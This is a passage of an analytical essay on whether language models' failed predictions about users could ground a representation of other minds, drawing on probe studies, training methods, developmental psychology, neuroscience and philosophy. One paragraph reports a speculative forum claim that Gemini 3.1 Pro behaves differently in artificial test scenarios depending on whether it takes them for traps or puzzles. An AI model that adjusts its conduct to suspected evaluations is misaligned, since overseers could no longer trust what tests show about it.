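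The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons across three kinds of game. The exception used a cruder way of reading the activations. In the game with A and B, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. The best response to its stated beliefs would also have earned more than its actual play.

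Sobotka and colleagues call what the activations contain "internal beliefs", but that term may be too strong for the opponent's tendency. A simple predictor given only the past moves did nearly as well as the probe, so the activations may hold little more than a tally of those moves. The term fits better for harder questions, such as which of two described types the opponent was, where the simple predictor was close to chance. In both cases, the model made poor use of the information in its activations. Steering the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more, but didn't reliably improve them.

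They also checked how the models revised their estimates of the opponent's type. Suppose one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A should then double the odds of the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. Llama's internal estimate changed by about the right amount early in the game, but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between its changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. If the changes also shrank over a long chat, the model would adjust less and less to a user who kept acting out of character.

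However, the prompt told the models to reply with a single letter and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, which are larger reasoning models, kept their advantage over hundreds of rounds in the rock-paper-scissors games. The weak connection between a model's estimates and its actions may therefore be mostly a problem for models that have to act without reasoning first.

### Learning from an unexpected reply

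A user's replies in conversation are harder to predict than moves in rock-paper-scissors because the user can reply in endless ways and never has to follow a rule. In *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023) tried to make a tutoring chatbot learn from its failed predictions. The paper takes the term "violation of expectation" from developmental psychology, where it means learning from the difference between a prediction and what happened.

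The chatbot ran on GPT-4. Before each message from the user, GPT-4 wrote down what the user might be thinking, what they were likely to say, and what further information would help. The program searched its stored facts about the user for that information, and GPT-4 revised its prediction. When the real message arrived, GPT-4 described how the prediction had gone wrong and drew conclusions about the user. The program stored these conclusions, which could remain available after the conversation ended, without changing the model's weights.

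Leer and colleagues compared 329 user messages from 59 conversations that used this method with 637 messages from 55 that didn't. GPT-4 graded the predictions.

| Grade | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

Excluding neutral grades, 36% of predictions were good with the method and 28% without it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). But the test treats every message as independent, although messages from the same conversation have a lot in common. The method also produced fewer very accurate predictions. The gain came entirely from the "somewhat accurate" grade, as it would if the revised predictions had become vaguer and therefore harder to call wrong.

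GPT-4 also graded its own predictions, and the study came from a company that was developing the method. Conversations using the method were only about half as long, probably partly because it slowed the chatbot down, so the two sets of messages came from different stages of a chat. The most serious problem is that the control version had neither the stored facts nor the second attempt at a prediction. The improvement could have come from the second attempt alone, and the results don't show that it came from learning from failure.

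An open model would allow a much better test. Researchers could measure the surprisal of each real message with the user's stored facts in the prompt, with another user's facts, and with none. If the model had learned about this particular user, only that user's facts should lower the surprisal.

### Changing the weights

More recent work uses people's replies to change a model's weights, the kind of change Sutton has in mind. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and Qwen3-4B's from 37.9 to 46.1, though the smaller model got slightly worse at hard technical prompts.

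Their method doesn't depend on whether the reply was surprising. It changes the probability of each word y in the assistant's answer according to

log p(y | conversation, reply) − log p(y | conversation),

where the conversation includes the earlier words of the answer. This is how much more likely the word would have been if the model had known what the user would say next. A complaint that the model fully expected can therefore cause a large change, while an astonishing remark about the weather should cause almost none. The people in these conversations were also replying to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues did test adaptation to individual users, one reply at a time, but with simulated users.

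*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains a model on real conversations, and it uses each person's long-term history to fit the model to them. It reports clear improvements for individual users. But the training data were fixed in advance, and the paper leaves it to future work to have a deployed model keep learning from its own conversations.

In the training method of Zeng and colleagues, the loss includes the surprisal of the user's reply, so failed predictions themselves change the model. The user normally sees only one draft, so after each conversation the researchers also asked the simulated user how it would have replied to the drafts the assistant had discarded, and used those replies as training targets too. Adding the prediction loss without changing the reward reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks,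 and also improved the results. More accurate predictions were also associated with larger improvements from revising a draft.

The method allows for replies that the assistant cannot predict. If only the user knows what tone they want, a forecast of their reaction is a guess, and revising a draft to suit it would make the assistant confidently wrong. The assistant can ask a question instead, though a version that Zeng and colleagues explicitly encouraged to ask questions did worse on every kind of task.

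This comes close to what Sutton says is missing, which is for a model to predict how someone will respond to its action, compare that prediction with what they did, and adjust its weights. But it happens only in training, with another language model as the user. After training, the assistant still predicts each reply and can take the real one into account for the rest of the conversation, but a wrong prediction no longer changes its weights.

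## Whether failed prediction could ground a representation of other minds

Sutton thinks nothing a user does can surprise a chat model. Even if he is wrong, and models do register their failed predictions about people, those failures may have nothing to do with minds, since dice are hard to predict too. The argument from failed prediction to other minds therefore depends on when unpredictability is a sign of a mind, and on whether a model could use that sign.

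### Unpredictable gadgets

People treat unpredictability as a weak sign of a mind. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that they could program Clocky to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02 for having a mind, intentions, emotions and similar qualities, and the predictable ones scored 1.69. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are near the bottom of the scale. The descriptions also differed in who controlled the gadget, so predictability wasn't the only thing that varied.

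In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The experiment varied only the mix of answers, which came in random order and had no connection with the questions.

| Asimo's ten answers | Entropy per answer (bits) | How predictable it seemed (1–5) | How much of a mind it seemed to have (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.87 |
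| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.72 | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 0.72 | 3.79 | 1.26 |

Visitors attributed more of a mind to Asimo when it seemed less predictable, although the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The last two rows have the same entropy, yet visitors found the robot that mostly said no easier to predict. Waytz and colleagues speculate that "no" was the right answer to more of the questions. If so, visitors were judging whether the answers made sense as well as how much they varied.

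Waytz and colleagues think people attribute minds to things because they want to make sense of them. In support of this, people who earned a dollar for each correct prediction of a robot's behaviour rated it as having more of a mind than people who just watched did (2.20 compared with 1.65 out of 7). Another explanation is that unpredictable behaviour reminds people of other people, but 24 of 39 other people said predictable movement was more typical of a human.

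People also felt better able to understand and predict things, such as a puppy or moving shapes, when they were told to describe them in human terms. Nobody tested whether their predictions improved. Predictions about Asimo couldn't have improved, because its answers didn't come from beliefs or wishes.

### Infants and imperfect contingency

The developmental psychologist John Watson suggested that from about four months infants prefer things that respond to them often but imperfectly, and that this preference draws their attention to people. A baby sees its leg move every time it kicks, but when it coos, its mother usually responds, though not always and not at once. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, trace the idea to Watson's early papers and to his chapter with György Gergely, *Early social-emotional development* (1999).

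The evidence for this preference is mixed. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) showed five-month-olds live video of their own legs alongside video that didn't follow their movements. The infants looked longer at the unrelated video. They could evidently detect the perfect match, but the alternative had no contingency, so the result doesn't show that they prefer an imperfect match. In *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, a small group of six-month-olds preferred the high contingency of being imitated.

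Tauzin and Gergely (2021) ran a better test in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution*. Ten-month-old infants watched two unfamiliar objects on a screen take turns making three sounds. In one version, the second object copied the first exactly, always answering A–B–C with A–B–C. In another, it kept part of the pattern and changed the rest, answering with A–D–E, for example. In a third, the sounds were random. One of the objects then turned towards one of two things at its sides. Infants looked more at that thing than at the other only if they had seen the partly predictable exchange.

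Random replies were no better than exact copies, so unpredictability alone had no effect. The reply had to both depend on what came before and add something. Tauzin and Gergely take the infants' looks as a sign that they saw the object as an agent. This attribution is modest, because an infant can look where something is facing without any idea of what it believes.

Even well-timed responses aren't always enough for people to treat an object as an agent. Beier and Carey had a furry box beep in reply to an experimenter while infants of 12 to 13 months watched. They kept the timing the same but varied what the experimenter did, such as talking to the box or clapping at it. Infants followed the box's turns in only some of these conditions, and adults used psychological terms for it in only some. The pattern suggested that both groups needed to see the exchange as social.

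### Surprise about a particular person

Brain imaging offers some evidence that people register surprises about a specific person's mind. *Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) reviews this evidence in terms of predictive coding, the theory that some neurons carry a prediction while others signal how far the input departs from it. If a brain region works this way, its overall activity should rise when something unexpected happens.

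The right temporoparietal junction, which responds to stories about beliefs, shows this pattern. It responds more when a poisoner in a story turns out to have thought the poison was sugar than when the poisoner meant to kill. Another study used a story about a husband who thought it would be fun if his wife had an affair. The region responded less to this belief if he belonged to a polyamorous cult than if he was an ordinary man from New Jersey. If he instead thought an affair would be awful, the region responded more when he belonged to the cult.

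But an absurd belief didn't change the region's response when it came from someone readers knew nothing about. "Will thinks the eggs will bounce" got the same response as "Will thinks the eggs will break", even though readers rated the first as more unexpected. Koster-Hale and Saxe suggest that the region predicts a person's beliefs from what the reader has learned about that person, not from general common sense. They also warn that this is a null result. If they are right, the region's response is much closer to what the argument from failure needs than a response to anything strange would be.

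Koster-Hale and Saxe acknowledge that the case for prediction error is still weak, because unexpected beliefs may just attract more attention or take longer to think about. In one result they describe, expected beliefs produced a weaker response but a more reliable pattern of activity, which attention explains less well. Richardson and Saxe (2019) list later studies in which these regions responded more to actions that were unexpected given a person's mental states.

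A later experiment gave the theory less support. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, scanned 49 adults as they watched events such as a ball passing through a wall or an agent taking a pointlessly long route. Both kinds of surprise engaged regions involved in attention. One region responded specifically to physical surprises, but the evidence for a specifically social prediction error was inconclusive. However, participants saw the agents act oddly without learning anything about the agents' beliefs, so the experiment didn't repeat the studies of poisoners and husbands.

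Predictive coding also poses a problem for the argument from failure, because an error signal requires an earlier prediction. A prediction about a husband's beliefs requires some representation of him, so on this theory, failure corrects a representation of someone's mind that already exists.

### Four test cases

The link between unpredictability and minds is easier to judge with some extreme cases.

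Anyone who tries to guess the next digit from a random number generator that produces digits from 0 to 9 will be wrong nine times out of ten. Attributing beliefs or wishes to the generator would not make the next digit easier to guess.

Curiosity-driven learners, programs rewarded for encountering things they fail to predict, are known to get stuck watching a television that shows noise. They can watch forever, because every frame is new and there is nothing to learn. If such a program's forecasts are calibrated, each frame has high surprisal, but the entropy is just as high, so excess surprise averages zero. A program rewarded for improving its predictions will stop watching. Infants may avoid getting stuck in a similar way, since Tauzin and Gergely cite evidence that they look longest at events of medium to high predictability.

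A woman always orders the lentil soup, and her friends never get her order wrong. She still has a mind, and they use what they know about it to predict her. If they know she orders the soup because she thinks it contains no dairy, they can predict that she will stop when she finds out it contains cream.

Finally, suppose a hotel guest arrives on a long flight, sleeps all night, and wakes thinking it is seven in the evening when it is seven in the morning. He comes downstairs, says good evening, asks for the dinner menu, and turns down a coffee because it would keep him awake. Each remark seems odd until someone works out that he thinks it is evening.

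| Case | Hard to predict? | Would a belief or an aim explain the failures? | Has a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | Yes | No | No |
| Television showing noise | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable friend | No | There are none to explain | Yes |
| Hotel guest | Yes, at first | Yes | Yes |

Unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mind, since a predictable friend still has one and an unpredictable random number generator does not. The useful evidence is a series of failed predictions that a hidden mental state would explain.

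"Explain" can have an exact meaning here. Let b be a belief that someone might hold, P(b) its probability before they say anything, and u₁, u₂ and so on their remarks. Attributing the belief is worthwhile when

Σ log [q(uₜ | b) / q(uₜ | not b)] > log [P(not b) / P(b)].

The left side is how much the belief reduces the total surprisal of the remarks, and the right side is the surprisal added by assuming something unlikely. Suppose each of the guest's remarks has probability 1 in 64 from an ordinary guest and 1 in 4 from one who thinks it is evening, and about 1 guest in 1,000 makes this mistake. Assuming the belief then adds about 10 bits and removes 4 bits per remark.

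| Odd remarks so far | Surprisal if he is an ordinary guest (bits) | Surprisal if he thinks it is evening, plus the cost of the belief (bits) | Odds that he thinks it is evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 1 to 64 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 64 to 1 |

One odd remark is better explained as a slip of the tongue. By the third, the mistaken belief is the better explanation, and it also helps predict what the guest will say next. The same comparison rules out attributing wants to the random number generator. Someone could say that it "wants" to produce 7, then 2, then 9, but listing the digits takes as many bits as the list saves.

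### The argument in steps

The argument from failed prediction to other minds can now be put in order:

1. The model registers that a prediction has failed.
2. It ties the failure to a source other than itself.
3. The failures have a structure, so that attributing beliefs or aims to that source would reduce them.
4. The model makes this attribution and uses it to predict the source.
5. Failed predictions therefore help to ground a representation of that mind.

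Grounding a representation, in this sense, means being part of why the model has it and why it is about this person. The four premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because they could all be true even if the failures contributed nothing. For example, a model might register the hotel guest's odd remarks but work out separately, from a line about jet lag, that he is confused about the time. The argument also needs the premise that the model makes the attribution because of the failures.

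The surprise signal that Asvin and Lindsey found is good evidence that language models register failed predictions, although nobody has checked whether it appears when a model reads a person's chat message. It also differs from the errors that predictive coding requires. Koster-Hale and Saxe propose many separate error signals, each for a particular feature, rather than a single signal for the overall amount of error. So far, researchers have measured something closer to the single signal in language models.

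Prediction error could in principle help separate self from other. *Predictive learning*, a paper on early cognitive development, points out that other people's behaviour leaves a higher prediction error than one's own even after learning. Post-trained models likewise predict their own text with more certainty than other text, and some also represent internally whose turn it is. But a high error indicates at most that the source is something other than the self. It doesn't distinguish a person from a noisy television, or Dana from Omar, whom the model has to tell apart. *Predictive learning* also assumes that an infant's predictor can't distinguish self from others at first.

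The premise about structure is mainly about people, and it is often true of them. Someone with a mistaken belief will say several odd things that fit together. But much of the surprisal in a real message comes from spelling, word choice and topic, and no belief would remove it. Even where a hidden state would remove surprisal, that state may not be mental. For example, a satnav with a ten-year-old map might keep directing a driver towards a bridge that no longer exists. Its directions make sense to anyone who knows the map's age. The outdated map corresponds to the guest's mistaken belief, and the destination corresponds to an aim.

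One reply is to accept the satnav as a very simple agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held roughly this view. He thought that having beliefs is largely a matter of behaving in ways that others can predict well by attributing beliefs to you. Anyone who thinks this view counts too many things as agents needs another test to distinguish people from satnavs, and failed predictions don't provide one. The working definition requires a state to carry information about what an agent believes or wants, but it doesn't specify what counts as an agent.

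Language models can distinguish a character's belief from the facts and use that belief to predict the character's behavior, but no one has shown that a failed prediction prompts them to do this. Studies of games come closest, though models might adjust to an opponent in those games just by counting its past moves.

### What failure could add

An observer can learn about someone's mind without being more surprised than expected. Suppose a waiter knows that half of a restaurant's customers are vegetarian and the other half always order steak. When a new customer orders steak, the surprisal is 1 bit, as the waiter expected, so excess surprise is zero. But the waiter now knows which kind of customer this is. A typing error in a message can have a surprisal of 10 bits and reveal nothing about the writer, because everyone makes such errors about equally often. Words are evidence about a mind to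 the extent that they are more likely to come from one kind of person than from another.

A serious objection to giving failure a special role is that an ideal reasoner who had already considered every possible belief would update on each remark in the same way, surprising or not. The reasoner would have considered the belief that it was evening from the start, with its probability of 1 in 1,000.

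No real reasoner keeps such a list. A hotel receptionist has perhaps three or four ideas about what a guest might be thinking, and none of them is that the guest has mistaken morning for evening. When the guest's remarks fit none of these ideas, the failure is a reason to look for another. This seems to be the best case for the argument, because surprise can prompt a new idea, whereas ordinary updating only shifts probability among existing ones.

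Some philosophers think people generally understand others this way. On one version of simulation theory, people start by assuming that others see things as they do, and change the assumption when it leads to wrong predictions. Koster-Hale and Saxe describe a related result from people guessing the preferences of strangers they knew almost nothing about. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly the more a stranger seemed to differ from them. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* similarly suggests that people learn about others partly with mechanisms they use to learn for themselves.

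A chat model could do something similar by starting with a representation of a typical user, which already includes beliefs and wishes, and noting where its predictions fail for the current user. The failures would then make that representation specific to one person rather than create it from nothing.

### When a signal is about something

Suppose a model's surprise signal does spike in response to the guest's "good evening". Whether the signal represents anything about him depends on what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

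According to causal-informational theories, which the philosopher Fred Dretske helped to develop, a state represents what it reliably carries information about, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature. A chat model's fixed weights don't rule out representation on this view, because a thermometer doesn't learn either. But the surprise signal carries information about how improbable a word was, and a misprint raises it just as the guest's greeting does, so it represents at most that the word was unlikely.

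These theories also have trouble explaining how a representation can be mistaken. A representation of the guest's mind has to be capable of being wrong about him. But if misprints and confused guests both trigger the signal, then it carries the information that one or the other has occurred, which is true whenever the signal is triggered.

Teleological theories, associated especially with Ruth Millikan, add that what a state represents depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Likewise, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it misrepresents when it fails to track it. Training can supply such a history for a language model, since it strengthens whatever lowers the loss. The surprise signal presumably survived training because it helped the model adjust its confidence.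 If so, its function concerns the next few words rather than anyone's beliefs.

Fixed weights are no objection on this account either. Evolution gave the frog's visual system the function of detecting prey, and the system keeps that function even though an individual frog doesn't evolve. Post-training complicates this, because the model had to predict everyone's words in pretraining but in post-training usually reads the user's words only to answer well. A teleologist who looks at the recent history might therefore say that the signal's function on a user's message is now to help the assistant reply.

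On a purely functional theory, what a state represents depends on what it does in the system now, regardless of its history. The relevant evidence would come from steering experiments, which so far show that the surprise signal changes the model's confidence but show no more specific effect.

Under these theories, the surprise signal alone does not represent the guest's mind, but a larger system that takes surprise as an input can, provided that it carries information about his beliefs and the model uses that information to predict him. If the model's weights are fixed, it can hold a correction about him only in its activations and in the text of the conversation, so the correction may be lost when the conversation ends. The representation would then be short-lived, as a person's can be when they think about a stranger for ten minutes and then forget him.

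### Learning about minds by predicting well

A rival explanation of how a model might come to represent minds does not depend on its failed predictions about a particular person. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model trained to predict text can infer properties of the person likely to have written it, including their goals and beliefs, and that these inferences then influence what it writes. The text never shows its author directly, but what one author writes tends to be consistent.

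Suppose half the writers on a gardening forum believe in planting by the phases of the moon and half think it is nonsense. Each post contains two sentences that reveal the writer's view. A model that ignores the writer needs 1 bit per sentence to encode that view, or 2 bits per post. A model that infers the view from the first sentence needs only 1 bit in total. Training will favour the second model, even if nobody on the forum says anything unexpected.

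*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a speculative forum post, extends this idea to post-training. It argues that rewarding a model for satisfying people gives it an incentive to map what users think and expect, including what they expect of the model. Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour in artificial test scenarios. If Gemini takes the scenario for a trap, it avoids the bait, but if it takes it for a puzzle or a simulation, it may decide that the tester expects bad behaviour. This difference could reflect a model of the tester's intentions, or the fact that characters in puzzles behave differently in text from characters in ethics tests.

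During training, the two routes are hard to separate. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for token i is

qᵢ − 1 if token i is the one that came, and qᵢ if it is not.

If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, all of these values would be zero and the weights would not change. Everything a model learns in pretraining therefore comes from predictions that gave the right token a probability below 1. In this sense, failed prediction grounds a model's representations of minds, but it grounds the model's knowledge of spelling and geography in the same way. Andreas's account is more informative because it explains why reducing these failures should lead the model to represent an author in particular.

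The argument from failure adds more to an account of a single conversation, where the model's weights don't change. But the latent-author view still covers most cases, since each message is evidence about its writer whether or not the model predicted it. The argument from failure adds something only in unusual cases like that of the hotel guest, where none of the writers the model had represented would have written the message.

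### Whose knowledge is it?

Learning about minds from text may also teach a model the bad habit of letting a character's behaviour depend on things that only the narrator knows. An argument from online discussions of AI alignment is that training rewards this habit because writers leave out irrelevant details. If a story about Anna's keys mentions a hole in the coat pocket, the hole will probably matter, so a good predictor should expect Anna to find the keys on the floor, and perhaps even to glance down as she walks in, although she has no idea that they were ever in the coat.

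Post-training might make this worse. If developers reward an assistant for producing the right answer whenever the model has it, the model gets little practice at playing someone who doesn't know the answer.

A leak of this kind would affect the second premise. If the model's own knowledge influenced its forecast of a user, the forecast could fail for that reason, and the model might then attribute a strange belief to a user who had behaved normally.

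The assistant's preferences may also affect the model's predictions about users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that set the assistant a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and asked for a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the user reported the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the assistant's preferences can't affect how a coin lands. But people rarely ask for poisoning scripts, so a model without preferences might also lean towards heads.

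Several models keep beliefs like Anna's separate from the facts, so the strongest version of the argument, that models can't distinguish what they know from what a character knows, is wrong. Keeping the two separate also often helps a model predict text, because detective stories and practical jokes make no sense to a reader who loses track of who knows what. The weaker version, that a model's own knowledge sometimes affects what it assumes a character knows, is plausible, but it is unknown how much this happens in ordinary conversation.

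### Attributing a mind and tracking one

The museum visitors judged whether Asimo had a mind at all, whereas predicting where Anna will look for her keys requires working out what is in her mind. These abilities sound closely related, and someone making the argument from failure could easily confuse the two.

Safety training discourages language models from claiming to be conscious or to have emotions. Researchers who removed its effects found that models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves and to technology was separate from their theory-of-mind ability, both in behaviour and in internal representations. Models with safety training also attributed less of a mind to animals than people do. So a model that denies that Asimo has a mind may still be good at tracking Anna's beliefs. Likewise, if a model rated unpredictable gadgets as having more of a mind, as people do, that would be poor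 evidence that it used its failed predictions to work out what anyone believed.

Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes early work on how a model represents the kind of partner it has. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat held 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself. The prompt described its partner as either a human, such as Gregory or Rebecca, or an AI, such as ChatGPT. The model asked more questions and used more filler words and more phrases about mental states with a supposed human, and it was more polite with a supposed AI. In all, 17 of 23 measures changed, but none changed when "a human" or "an AI" appeared in the prompt only as a code word.

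Probes on the model's activations identified the partner's label with up to 79.5% accuracy, compared with at most 55% for the code word. Steering along the probes' directions changed 13 of 21 measures, so the model uses something in those activations, though it may be largely a style. When Metzgar steered the model towards "human" and asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, the advice included stage directions such as "giggle" and "blush".

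Metzgar also compared the probes' directions with directions for particular ideas, such as a human calming down versus an AI running a cooldown routine. Directions for mental ideas matched the probes' directions better than directions for how a human body or an AI repairs itself. The repair examples also contrast humans with AIs, so the words "human" and "AI" alone don't explain the match. Whether the mental ideas influence the conversation is still under investigation.

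The model's adjustments weren't much like people's either. Metzgar had 23 people talk to partners labelled human or AI while lying in a brain scanner. By Metzgar's count, only 4 of the 23 measures changed with the label, and some differences were in the opposite direction from the model's. People used more phrases about mental states with the supposed AI. Their conversation quality was higher with the supposed human, whereas the model's was higher with the supposed AI. Metzgar asks whether the model has a structured theory of its partner's mind or has only learned that text involving humans contains more questions, and the results fit both explanations.

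Even on the more generous reading, the model would know only what category the other agent belongs to. Knowing that the hotel guest is human makes it more likely that he can be mistaken about the time, but the receptionist still has to work out that he thinks it is evening.
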